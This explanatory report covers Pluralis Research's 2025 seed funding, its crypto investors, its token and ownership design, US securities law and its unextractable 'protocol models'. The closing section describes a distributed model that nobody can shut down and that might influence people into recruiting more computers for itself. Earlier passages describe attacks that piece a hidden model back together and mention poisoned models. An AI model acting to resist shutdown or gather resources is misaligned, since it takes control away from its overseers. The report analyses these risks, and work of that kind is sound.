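# Pluralis Research's 2025 seed funding and its crypto investors

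## What is Pluralis Research, and who funded it in 2025?

Pluralis Research is a start-up that develops ways to train large AI models over the ordinary internet, using computers that belong to many people and organisations. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta train their models in data centres, where thousands of processors sit close together and are connected by very fast links. Pluralis wants outside participants to supply the computing power instead and jointly own the resulting model. It describes itself as a research lab for decentralised AI, and one of its job notices lists New York and Melbourne as its two hubs.

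On 19 March 2025, Pluralis Research announced it had raised US$7.6 million. The money came from six venture capital firms and at least two individuals, most of whom had a record in crypto.

Alexander Long, the founder and chief executive, holds a doctorate in computer science and spent more than three years at Amazon as an AI engineer, according to *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025), the Fortune article that broke the story. In his own announcement, *A Third Path*, Long (2025) dates the start of Pluralis to December 2023 and its first planning document to January 2024. The company's press release, partly reproduced in Simplify's job-site profile *Pluralis Research*, gives early 2024 as the founding date. The dates probably differ because the work started shortly before the company was set up.

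Long says all but one of the researchers he spoke to at the start disagreed with him. A senior figure at a leading AI lab told a friend that the proposal would break "training physics". Long now calls the decision to go ahead irrational, but he thought the potential reward was large enough to justify trying even if the odds were low.

Long recruited mostly from Amazon, his old employer. Variant, one of the investors, counted five machine-learning PhDs on the team, all of whom had left AI research at Amazon. *Our Investment in Pluralis*, a post by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma of the co-lead investor CoinFund, lists Gil Avraham, Yan Zuo, Sameera Ramasinghe and Ajanthan Thalaiyasingam, who with Long make five. Weiss counted seven researchers besides Long, so the company may have hired between the two counts.

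Pluralis had no product in March 2025, so investors funded it almost entirely because of these people. Long told Weiss he had raised the money on the claim that "this team is the right team to try and tackle this problem".

### Weights, tokens and Protocol Learning

A large language model consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. Whoever holds all the weights can run the trained model to answer users, which is called inference. Revenue would come from inference, since users pay for answers. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models. This is usually called open weights.

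Machines can share the work of training a model in two ways. In data parallelism, each machine holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own portion of the data, and the machines then synchronize their copies. This works fairly well over slow connections. But every machine needs room for the entire model, so, as Weiss explained, small machines limit how large the model can be.

Model parallelism splits the model itself across machines, so that none needs to hold all of it. The first machine runs the input through its part of the model and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The last machine compares the output with the correct answer and sends correction signals, called gradients, back along the chain so that each machine can adjust the weights it holds. Long estimates that machines send each other tens to hundreds of megabytes on each forward and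 backward pass. Sending 100 megabytes takes eight seconds on a connection of 100 megabits per second, and a training run needs a great many such transfers. Data centres use very fast cabling to keep these delays short, but over home connections most of the processors would spend their time waiting.

Pluralis exists to solve that problem. Long wrote in March 2025 that all decentralised training efforts were still data-parallel, and he described low-bandwidth model parallelism as an unsolved research challenge. Brukhman and colleagues were more optimistic, citing proofs of concept from two other start-ups, Prime Intellect and Gensyn, as evidence against the general view that decentralised training is infeasible. But if Long was right that all existing efforts were data-parallel, those results were little evidence that the harder model-parallel approach would work.

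In Protocol Learning, the company's name for its scheme, many participants train and serve a model together, each holding only part of it and owning a share. Splitting the model saves memory and also prevents anyone from running it elsewhere, because nobody has all the weights. People who want answers therefore have to use the network, which can charge them. Long calls such models "unmaterializable", but the more common word is "unextractable", meaning that participants can train and use the model but none of them can obtain its full weights for less than it would cost to train it again.

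Crypto is one possible way to divide ownership of the model. Variant expects the people who supply computing power and data to receive tokens that carry a claim on the model's future inference revenue. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party controls it. In *A Third Path*, Long wrote of "partial model ownership" but left its form open and did not mention tokens or blockchains. The technical problem he set out to solve would be the same if the ownership records were kept in an ordinary database.

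### The investors

Union Square Ventures and CoinFund led the round. Weiss lists four more firms (Topology, Variant, Eden Block and Bodhi Ventures) and two individuals (Balaji Srinivasan and Clem Delangue). Some of these investors focus entirely on crypto, while others have only slight ties to it.

CoinFund counts itself among the first "cryptonative" investment firms, and its founder and chief executive, Jake Brukhman, co-wrote the post on Pluralis. The firm had also been investing in AI for some time. It lists Gensyn, Worldcoin, Giza, Sindri and Bagel among its AI investments, and it co-led the $5.5 million seed round that Prime Intellect (2024) announced in April of that year. Brukhman told Weiss that if Pluralis succeeds "this is going to change the world", a remark that describes the size of the payoff but doesn't address how likely it is.

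Jesse Walden founded Variant in 2020 as a crypto-focused firm after working at Andreessen Horowitz. Its founding thesis is that crypto lets the users of a network become its owners, and it presented Pluralis as a direct application of that thesis. The firm has since moved somewhat towards AI in general. Roberts (2026) reported in *Variant raises $222 million for new fund with a thesis of AI* that Walden had widened the thesis to "autonomy", which he says includes AI agents as well as crypto. Walden also conceded to Roberts that the "Web3" internet, in which users would own the services they use through blockchains, had not arrived as its proponents pictured it.

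Eden Block and Bodhi Ventures both have a background in Web3. Eden Block led Gensyn's seed round in 2022, according to *Gensyn complete $6.5 million Series Seed funding round* (2022), a notice from the law firm Goodwin that calls the investor a research-centred fund for Web 3.0. Bloomberg Law's *Optiver Steps Toward AI, Crypto Startup Exposure with VC Stake* (2026) describes Eden Block's focus as crypto and AI. Bodhi was founded in 2022. According to the start-up directory PL Network, it mainly backs crypto networks and helps founders design their tokens, but also invests in AI, robotics and other hardware. DefiLlama, a database of crypto projects, lists 3Jane, a blockchain-based credit market, among Bodhi's other investments.

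Topology is harder to classify. Casey Caruso, a former Google engineer who once worked at the crypto investor Paradigm, runs it alone. *This 31-year-old Google alum raised $75 million for a frontier tech fund* (Hinchliffe, 2024) lists its fields as AI, decentralized networks, neurotechnology, aerospace and robotics, and a company like Pluralis fits the first two. In the same interview, Caruso complained that "a lot of money is being lit on fire" in AI research labs and said she was looking for companies that turn AI into real businesses, but three months later her fund appeared among the backers of Pluralis, a research lab without a product.

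Union Square Ventures, the best-known name on the list, is not strictly a crypto investor. The New York firm, which has been investing since 2004, calls its partners generalists and lists "web3 & decentralized systems" as one category among social media, health, energy and others. Crypto has still been a large part of its business. Clark, in *Union Square Ventures Doubles Down on Climate With $200 Million Fund*, names the crypto exchange Coinbase alongside Twitter and Etsy as the early stakes that made its reputation. The firm expected around 30% of investments from its $250 million 2021 fund to be crypto-related, a share it described as normal for its recent funds, according to The Block's *Union Square Ventures expects to invest 'around 30%' of its new $250m* (2021). That estimate came four years before the Pluralis deal, so it is better evidence of the firm's general habits than of its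 thinking on this investment.

Union Square Ventures' stated reasons for backing Pluralis also differ from Variant's. Its post was about "Actually Open AI" and didn't mention crypto or tokens, although it said that models would be "protocol-owned" and that usage revenue would go back to contributors. The post also included a safety argument from Albert Wenger, a partner at the firm. He thinks that having no superintelligent systems is safest, that having only one is most dangerous, and that the odds improve as the number rises above one. This claim is contestable, and the post offered no evidence for it, but it does suggest that at least one of the two lead investors was interested in more than a token.

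Weiss calls Srinivasan, one of the individual investors, a prominent crypto investor. Delangue is a co-founder and the chief executive of Hugging Face, where developers publish and download open AI models, so it is slightly surprising that he backed Pluralis, whose models nobody can download. He also invested in Prime Intellect twice, first in its 2024 seed round and again in the financing described in Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), three weeks before the Pluralis announcement.

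Three of the eight named backers, CoinFund, Eden Block and Delangue, had already invested in another company working on decentralised training. Pluralis looks like one of several bets they made on the field, so their backing is weak evidence that they thought Long's method would beat the alternatives.

### The sum and the terms

The sources that give an amount all put it at $7.6 million, but they differ on what it covers. Weiss says it combines pre-seed funding, the first small investment in a new company, with the larger seed investment that usually follows. Long and Union Square Ventures both call it a "$7.6M seed round". Brukhman and colleagues describe a pre-seed investment in 2024 and a separate "current" seed round, but give no amount for either.

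Weiss is probably right. He had interviewed Long, he is the only one who spells out what the sum includes, and founders and investors often use "seed round" loosely for everything a company has raised so far. If he is right, some of the money reached Pluralis in 2024 and the seed round itself came to less than $7.6 million. If Long's wording is exact, the total was higher by the amount the pre-seed investors put in. Nobody has published separate figures for the pre-seed and seed rounds.

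Raising.fi's database entry, *Pluralis Research*, lists a larger total of $15.2 million from two rounds, dated 19 and 21 March 2025. It almost certainly counts one announcement twice, because the total is exactly double $7.6 million, the dates are only two days apart, and the one round it shows in full is the $7.6 million seed. VCBacked's database entry, also titled *Pluralis Research*, gives a total of $7.6 million.

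Either way, the entire round would not have paid for pretraining one foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots), which Variant estimates costs tens of millions of dollars. The money could pay researchers, but the computing power for large models would have to come from contributors. Long plans to solve the research problem first, then start several large training runs in which contributors earn part-ownership, and then let the market build up to a run larger than any lab's.

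The investors received equity and a token warrant. Equity means shares in the company, which pay off if another firm buys Pluralis, or if Pluralis lists on a stock exchange or distributes profits. A token warrant is a right to receive or buy tokens if the company issues them. Investors in crypto start-ups have reason to want both, because the value of a successful network may end up in its token and leave the company's shares with little. Long told Weiss that the warrant applies only if Pluralis decides to launch a cryptocurrency. The company had not committed to launching one.

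Weiss's report is the only public source for these terms. Long, CoinFund, Union Square Ventures and Variant did not mention the warrant in their announcements. The parties have not disclosed the valuation, how much each investor put in or what stake each received. They also have not disclosed how many tokens the warrant covers, the price or how long the warrant lasts. It is unclear whether the "future cryptocurrency" in the warrant would be the token that Variant describes, which would belong to the contributors to a particular model. If so, investors and contributors would share the same revenue.

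### Funding since March 2025

Pluralis had announced no further funding round by early December 2026. Pluralis Research's *Research Scientist* (2026), a recruitment notice dated 1 September, still names Union Square Ventures "and other tier-1 investors" as the company's backers and mentions no new money. VCBacked lists the latest funding as March 2025. Pluralis could have extended the round without announcing it, since private companies can raise money without publicity. The notice also shows that Pluralis was still hiring, with pay weighted towards shares, and had carried out training runs in the meantime.

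Prime Intellect is a useful comparison because it raised a seed round of similar size a year earlier. In 2026 it raised $130 million in a round led by Radical Ventures, with participation from Nvidia's venture arm, according to Intel Capital, which also invested. But Prime Intellect runs a marketplace for computing power and sells tools to companies that want to train their own models, so its investors had an existing business to evaluate.

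## How are contributors and investors supposed to make money?

Contributors, the outside people and organisations that supply computing power to a training run, would receive part-ownership of the model instead of a wage. They would make money only if people later paid to use the model. Long (2024) set out this scheme in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* in October 2024, five months before Pluralis announced its funding.

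### From computation to revenue

A model designer starts a training run and has to convince others that the model will be worth training. The designer trains it alone at first, using some computing power and earning a stake in return. Other contributors then join, and the network credits them with ownership in proportion to the computation it has verified.

Ownership takes the form of credentials. The network answers a user's request only if it comes with a valid credential, and users can't avoid this by running the model elsewhere. Contributors sell their credentials to users at the market price. Each credential works once, and after a user spends it, the network issues a new one to the trainers, who can sell that too.

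A credential is therefore rather like a ticket, though Long calls it fractional ownership of the model. A user who buys one can use it only once, while a trainer keeps receiving new ones for as long as the model has users. The lasting asset is the right to receive those new credentials, and Long doesn't explain whether trainers could sell it. Two months later, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) required credentials to be transferable but left the technical details to later work.

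Somebody also has to run the model once training ends. Long expects the trainers to do this, since they profit from its use, but he includes no separate payment for it. He concedes in the second paper that a data centre could run the same model more cheaply than the network. Contributors would then compete with companies that have lower costs, and would have to cover the cost of serving users before making a profit.

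Early contributors take more risk, because nobody knows yet how well the model will perform, and Long wants to give them more ownership in return. One of his suggestions is to weight each contribution by the model's training loss at the time, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are and falls as training proceeds. For example, if two contributors supply equal amounts of computation, one when the loss is 8 and the other when it is 3, the first gets 8/11 of the ownership they share, or 73%, and the second gets 27%.

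The effect on the whole model would be smaller than this suggests, because the loss drops steeply at the start and most of the computation happens afterwards. If 1% of the computation is done at a loss of 8 and the other 99% at a loss of 3, the contributors of the early 1% earn about 2.6% of the model. The formula also reflects only technical risk. Someone who joins at a loss of 3 can see that training is working but doesn't know whether anyone will pay for the result.

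Suppose contributors spend $10 million on a training run and together own 70% of the model, with the other 30% going to the company, its staff and its investors. The contributors break even only when the model's revenue after serving costs reaches about $14.3 million, since 70% of that is $10 million. If they expect only one run in four to earn anything, a successful model has to bring in about $57 million after serving costs for them to break even on average.

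### Why not pay cash?

Long thinks volunteers could never supply enough computing power for a large model. According to Long, the biggest volunteer network, Folding@home, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations a second) in March 2020, while the chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could manage roughly 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin rewards the people who run its computers, and in 2022 those computers used about 70 times as much electricity as Meta's chips would. This is good evidence that rewards attract computing power, but weaker evidence that model ownership would attract it, because Bitcoin miners receive something they can sell the same day.

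The simplest reward would be a fixed rate for each unit of verified computation. Long gives four reasons against it, and the most convincing is that somebody would have to raise the money first. Whoever provided the money would decide which models to train, and there would be little point in training over the internet unless it was cheaper than using a data centre. Long sees the same problem with grants, such as the one that funded BLOOM, an open model designed by about 1,000 researchers. Its final training run cost around €3 million.

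Part-ownership removes the need for one large funder but doesn't make the run cheaper. In the illustration above, the contributors have to put up the $10 million themselves and then wait to get it back. Long notes that data centres could also join these runs and earn ownership. A data-centre owner can wait much more easily than someone with one graphics card at home, so a few large contributors could easily end up owning most of a model.

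Two of the other reasons concern the banking system. Long argues that international payments are too slow and expensive for huge numbers of tiny transfers, and that relying on banks would exclude some people. These are arguments against bank transfers more than against fixed rates. He defines a fixed rate as payment in anything whose value lies outside the model, so a network could pay contributors a fixed rate in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a constant value against a currency such as the dollar. In July 2025, after Long wrote, Congress passed a law to regulate dollar stablecoins. It takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026). Even contributors who received credentials would still have to turn them into ordinary money to pay their electricity bills.

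The last reason is that contributors paid a fixed rate have no stake in how the model turns out, so they may submit useless work that barely passes the checks. Owners have a reason to do the work properly, because a bad model lowers the value of their share.

I think this holds for large owners but hardly at all for small ones, who are the people the scheme is meant to bring in. A contributor who will own 0.01% of a model might save $500 by faking some of the work. If the fake work makes the model worth $50,000 less, the contributor loses $5 and is still $495 better off.

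Part-ownership has one advantage over cash, which is that contributors choose which runs to join and so bet their computing power on the models they expect people to use. Long compares this to a prediction market and points out that contributors could spread their bets over several runs.

### Checking the work

Pluralis would have to catch fake work however it rewarded people, because random numbers take almost no computation to produce, while real gradients take a lot. Ideally, contributors would send a compact proof that they had done each calculation correctly, but Long wrote in December 2024 that no effective method existed for the largest models. One difficulty is that two computers can run the same calculation correctly and get slightly different results, because of rounding and the order in which they add numbers, so a checker can't just look for an exact match.

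His alternative combines spot checks with deposits. Contributors put down money before they submit work. The network then recalculates a sample of the results and destroys the deposit of anyone whose answer is too far off.

The size of the deposit depends on how often the network checks contributors' work. If it checks 1% of the work, the deposit has to be roughly 100 times what someone saves by cheating, because they would lose it only one time in a hundred. A calculation that costs one cent would need a deposit of about a dollar. More frequent checks would allow smaller deposits, but the network would use more of its computing power to repeat work. Long acknowledges that contributors would then need spare capital as well as a computer, which undercuts his earlier claim that a device and an internet connection would be enough.

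Long also points out that training can tolerate some incorrect work. That protects the model but not the honest contributors, because undetected cheats would still take a share of the ownership.

### What the investors describe

Three of the investors explained their reasoning in public, and they describe different ways for inference revenue to reach the owners.

Variant's version is the closest to a conventional investment because people can earn income by holding its revenue token, whereas a trainer in Long's scheme has to sell credentials. The owners would also include people who supply data, whom Long's article leaves out.

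Union Square Ventures counts ideas as contributions, so a researcher could earn a share of the revenue by designing a model "without needing to own massive compute infrastructure". Long, however, requires designers to put in computing power at the start so that they won't launch runs they don't believe in.

Brukhman and colleagues argue that people would pay to use the model because nobody can extract its weights, but they don't say how the network would divide the money. They also note that anyone could copy the training setup, which limits prices because another group could train a similar model and charge less.

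None of the three firms estimated how much a model might earn or explained how Pluralis Research's shareholders would make money. Long wants all of a model's revenue to go back to its trainers. Taken literally, that leaves nothing for the company or its shareholders unless Pluralis trains models itself, charges a fee or holds tokens.

### The token warrant

The investors' token warrant gives them one way to make money without waiting for Pluralis to list its shares or find a buyer. Suppose that an investor owns 10% of the company and that the company reserves 30% of all tokens for insiders, meaning its founders, staff and investors. If it splits those tokens in proportion to shareholdings, the investor gets 10% of 30%, or 3% of all tokens, and can sell them once they trade on an exchange.

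Tokens set aside for insiders reduce the contributors' share. With 30% set aside, contributors own 70% and break even at $14.3 million, as before. Setting aside 40% raises their break-even point to about $16.7 million.

Shareholders and token holders would also compete for the same revenue. Suppose a model earns $20 million after serving costs. If all of it goes to token holders, the contributors get $14 million, the investor gets $600,000 and the company's shares earn nothing. If the company first takes a 20% fee and passes it all to shareholders, the contributors' income falls to $11.2 million, while the investor's rises to $880,000, of which $480,000 comes from tokens and $400,000 from shares.

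An investor who holds both shares and tokens therefore still gains when money moves from token holders to the company. For every dollar moved, this investor loses 3 cents on tokens and gains 10 cents on shares, while the contributors lose 70 cents. Contributors would want a limit on the fee that the company couldn't change by itself. Long's article contains no such limit, since in it the trainers get everything.

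### Nous Research and speculation

Investors in this field have been willing to value tokens very early. Nous Research also trains models on computers in different places. Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, reported that Nous had raised $50 million, almost all from the crypto investor Paradigm, at a token valuation of $1 billion. That figure is the value of all the project's tokens together, not the company's shares, so $50 million would buy about 5% of the tokens. But Nous had not decided whether to reward users with its own token or with the Solana blockchain's existing currency.

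Pluralis raised less than a sixth as much as Nous, and its investors bought shares, with tokens as an optional extra. That looks more cautious, although the comparison is rough because Pluralis's valuation is unknown. Nous also planned to spend much of its money on computing power, which is the capital-first approach that Long wanted to avoid.

Early token prices matter because Long's case for ownership depends on contributors earning nothing unless people use the model. If they can sell their stakes to speculators during training, they can profit from a model that nobody uses, and computing power will go to whichever project has the most excited buyers. But early trading would also let contributors cover their costs before the model was finished and pass the risk to people who want it. Pluralis could ban sales until the model had paying users, but the wait would be hardest for the contributors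 with the least money.

### Securities law

A token that pays out revenue may count as a security in the United States. Its issuer would then have to register the offering with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. The usual test, from the 1946 Supreme Court case *Howey*, is whether people are investing money in a common enterprise and expecting profits from the efforts of others.

In March 2026, the SEC published its view of how the law applies to crypto. The SEC treats a token that works as a ticket, membership or credential as a "digital tool", which is not in itself a security, as long as it carries no right to a business's future income. Long's credentials fit this definition quite well when a user buys one to get an answer, but Variant's token fits badly because it is a claim on future income. Pluralis could argue that the income belongs to a network, not a business, but that would be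 hard to defend while the company was still building the network and organising the training runs.

Under the SEC's interpretation, even a token that serves as an access credential can become part of an investment contract, which is a security, if the issuer sells it by promising to build a network and explaining how buyers will profit from that work.

Contributors are in a better legal position than people who buy tokens for cash. The SEC regards the rewards for Bitcoin-style mining as payment for services because miners earn them with their own computers. Contributors to a training run could make the same argument, but the SEC limited this view to mining on certain blockchains, and the value of a stake in a model would depend heavily on the designers and the company. Someone who pays cash for a stake and waits for revenue can't claim to be providing a service.

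In August 2026, the SEC proposed new exemptions for crypto offerings. The limits would be $5 million over four years for start-ups and $75 million a year for larger offerings, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). The exemptions would apply only if the token is not a security, so a token with a claim on revenue might not qualify. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell adds that the exemptions would not cover a single contract for both tokens and company stock.

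To use the larger exemption, a company would also have to be American, hold more than half of its assets in the country, and have mostly American citizens or residents as its executives or directors. Pluralis might struggle to meet these requirements, since one of its two hubs is in Melbourne. Contributors would benefit somewhat from the proposal, because issuers would have to disclose insiders' token holdings and the schedule for releasing tokens.

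The proposal was not final in early December 2026. *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported in late November that Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen had urged the SEC to withdraw two of its crypto measures. Congress hasn't settled the matter either. The Clarity Act, a broader bill on crypto markets, failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September, 49 to 50 (EconoTimes, *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms*, 2026).

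SEC chair Paul Atkins has also said staff should start work on formal rules for tokenised securities in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026). If Pluralis issues the kind of token Variant describes, those rules will probably matter more to it than the exemptions proposed in August.

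## Can a model be open if nobody can download it?

A model that nobody can download doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires public weights. Pluralis plans to publish the architecture, data and training code of its models and let outsiders join the training, but nobody could download the trained model. Long calls this a "single compromise" that keeps the benefits of open source while letting contributors earn a return.

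### The case for withholding the weights

Long concedes that a data centre could serve a model more cheaply than the network. He argues that if the weights are public, users will therefore go to the cheaper host, and the people who paid for the training won't get their money back. Contributors who foresee this won't join, so the weights have to stay out of everyone's reach.

There is good evidence that other hosts take the business. On 26 August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access to it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between hosts. Zhang reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* that, according to the research group Epoch AI, twelve competitors were serving the model within about a day and 26 by mid-September, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu. Epoch found that Zhipu's share of the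 traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, although total use of the model grew 17%. It also estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek.

Companies that train open models can still earn money. The research firm Rhodium Group puts Zhipu's annualised revenue at $1.8 billion and Moonshot's at $1 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue Despite Growing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, have annualised revenue of $40 billion and $65 billion. Openness can't explain the whole gap, because the companies also differ in their prices, customers and models. DeepSeek earns an estimated gross margin of 70–80% on its V4 models because it runs them very efficiently. Pluralis couldn't match that margin if its network costs more to run than a data centre.

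Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) calls it a misconception that open models don't make money, but two of its examples, Groq and Fireworks, host other people's models. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports that cloud platforms usually pay the original developer no licence fee. It also reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent 2.5 times its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. Developers like MiniMax can rely on investors while they grow, but a contributor with one graphics card can't.

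Developers have other ways to charge. Zhipu made 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, at a gross margin of about 49%, but it has since cut back because each installation needs so much work. Moonshot is trying a licence. It published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate commercial agreement. It is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the related revenue from the big cloud companies. Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, reported that other Chinese developers could do the same.

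A licence like Moonshot's is the most direct alternative to hiding the weights, but Moonshot may struggle to enforce it because the law hasn't settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights. Pluralis could still have tried such a licence, collecting the fees and passing them on. Long wanted ownership that "does not rely on contracts or external enforcement", which rules out a licence. The need for a return therefore leads to hidden weights only when combined with Long's wish to avoid depending on a company or the courts.

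Long also predicted in 2024 that companies would stop giving away expensive models. That hasn't happened yet. In September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### How to stop people collecting the pieces

Splitting a model across many computers doesn't keep it secret for long. Someone could join the network, copy the piece they receive, leave, and rejoin under a new name to get another piece. To guard against this, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes to keep changing the pieces so that copies from different times don't fit together.

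Suppose the first piece of a model multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The network then picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first piece's weight by it, and divides the second piece's weight by it. The weights are now 12 and 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. But a thief who copied the first piece before the change and the second piece after it has 6 and 2.5, so the stolen model multiplies by 15.

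A real model uses a large random matrix instead of a single random number, and the second piece uses the matrix's inverse. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model the researchers tested, each matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million entries. The two machines delete each matrix after using it, and every later change applies a new one. To join pieces from different times, a thief needs the product of all the matrices used in between. A participant sees the latest matrix, which is enough to join pieces from before and after a single change, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they receive a piece.

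Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two small language models, and the models' predictions stayed almost exactly the same. At lower numerical precision, rounding errors built up until the models were useless, but keeping a high-precision copy on disk solved this. With a change every 30 seconds, answering users took about 3% more time and 10% more graphics memory. Three sizes of GPT-2 trained with the changes reached practically the same loss as without them, and training took 1.6% longer. The method doesn't work with Adam, a very common training algorithm, because Adam stores squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs needed to transform them. The researchers used a newer algorithm called Muon instead.

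They then tested what a thief could do with a full set of mismatched pieces. The assembled model initially performed about as badly as one with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch.

That is a high cost for an individual, but it falls short of Long's own standard of 100% for an unextractable model. If contributors spend $10 million on a model, a rival who has collected the pieces could rebuild it for about $6 million and then serve it from a cheaper data centre. Long and colleagues consider anything above 10% very likely to be out of reach for attackers, which may be true of hobbyists but isn't true of AI companies.

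The protection also depends on how many machines an attacker controls. The paper says that most participants must be honest, but its formula implies a much stricter requirement. For a transformer, the usual design for language models, an attacker needs to get every piece within three consecutive time steps. When 3pR is small, the chance of this is roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each piece, S the number of pieces and T the number of time steps.

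Suppose a model is split into 20 pieces, with five copies of each, and the network reassigns its machines at random every 30 seconds for a year. An attacker with 1% of the machines has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the whole model. With 5% of the machines, the chance is about 98%, according to the exact version of the formula. Long and colleagues suggest leaving machines where they are, which would make the attack much harder. But it would still be a problem for small networks, where a few friends could easily own 5% of the machines, and for any network that a large data centre joins.

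Two other attacks don't require retraining from mismatched pieces. A thief who sees the same inputs pass through the model at two different times can recover the missing matrix with ordinary algebra. Long and colleagues think this is impractical and easy to block, but paying users could send the same prompt twice, so the network would need to block it. Anyone can also train a new model on the old one's answers. The changing matrices don't prevent this, and companies with closed models face the same problem.

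All the experiments were simulations on a single machine. The researchers didn't test the method on a real network or against attacks that use clues such as timing.

### Is it open source?

Pluralis's plan gives people some rights that they don't have with open weights, and takes away others.

| | Open weights | A company's paid interface | Pluralis's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the model | Weights yes, data and training code often no | No | Data and training code yes, weights no |
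| Run it privately | Yes, with enough hardware | No | No |
| Modify it | Yes, within the licence | Only in ways the company offers | Only through the network's shared governance |
| Join the training | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Share the revenue | Only by selling a service based on it | No | Yes, in return for contributions |

Some businesses care a lot about running a model privately. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that open weights were more popular in heavily regulated industries than elsewhere. One software executive told Kulp that the attractions included lower costs, faster responses and less risk that an AI lab would build a competing product. Pluralis's network would suit such customers badly because at least the first machine in the chain has to read the user's prompt, and that machine may belong to a stranger, whereas a paid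 interface is run by a known company that the customer can sue.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has also written one for open-source AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must release the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Pluralis could meet the requirements for code and data, but not for weights. It also fails the requirement on use, because nobody can run the model without a credential from the network.

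Long's March 2025 claim that "there is no open-source AI" holds for the leading models but not for AI in general. His reason was that people can't see the training data of models such as Llama or take part in their development. The Open Source Initiative's definition excludes Llama too. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the definition requires. But a January 2025 presentation from the OSPO Alliance lists several models that count as open source, including OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code.

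Long anticipated the objection that a model without public weights isn't open source. In October 2024 he replied that "openness of setup" matters more for understanding how a model behaves, because it protects users from poisoned models, which someone has secretly trained to misbehave in certain situations. In March 2025 he claimed "far stronger auditability" than sharing the weights would give.

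Public data makes some kinds of poisoning easier to find. But the recipe alone can't show what the finished model will do, and to check that the network followed it, an outsider would have to pay to repeat the whole training run. Contributors could also submit harmful updates that appear nowhere in the public data. The 2025 paper, which Long co-wrote, concedes that hiding the weights prevents safety evaluations, such as checks for unwanted correlations inside the model. That limitation is hard to reconcile with stronger auditability.

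The reply also treats the setup and the weights as alternatives, but OLMo's developers have released both. Hiding the weights provides a way to charge users, but it doesn't make the model more open. "Open training" would be an accurate name for Pluralis's plan and would avoid confusion with open source.

### Did the investors cause this design?

The seed investors probably didn't prompt the decision to hide the weights. Long says the fundamental plan hasn't changed since his first planning document of January 2024, but that document isn't public. The earliest public version is his October 2024 article, which predates the seed announcement and already includes hidden weights, part-ownership and the reply about open source.

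However, CoinFund may have been involved before October. Its pre-seed investment also dates from 2024, and Brukhman and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that they had worked closely with Long over the previous year. They could have influenced the article, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The evidence is much stronger that investors chose Pluralis because they liked the design it already had. Brukhman and colleagues praised the hidden weights as a "critical innovation" that gives an open technology a business model. Union Square Ventures (USV) had been looking for something similar. Its essay *Four Futures*, carried by the newsletter In transit on 17 December 2024, describes a future of "actually open AI" with many competing models, in which crypto tokens might gain value as the money that AI agents use. Three months later, USV used the phrase "actually open AI" to announce its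 investment in Pluralis. But the essay mentions decentralised training under a different future, in which a few closed models dominate, so Pluralis matches USV's earlier thinking less closely than the announcement suggests.

CoinFund invested in Prime Intellect, which can earn money without a secret model. This is further evidence that crypto investors don't insist on hidden weights.

The funding could still keep the design in place. If Pluralis later published its weights, it would give up the main source of revenue behind any future token. Its investors hold a warrant for those tokens, so they would have a reason to object, whatever part they played in the original plan.

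### A model that nobody can turn off

In December 2024 Long described the "No-Off Problem", which he considers the greatest long-term risk of his own scheme. A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but a model on Pluralis's network would keep running as long as enough participants stayed online to hold all its pieces. Stopping it would require nearly all of them to give up their income and leave at about the same time, and new participants would have to turn down the money. Long adds that a model able to influence people could recruit more computers for itself.

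He suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it and deliberately submitting bad work until it fails, accepting the loss of their deposits. But this works only if the network is fairly bad at catching fake work, so protecting honest contributors from cheats also makes it harder for anyone to stop a Pluralis run this way.

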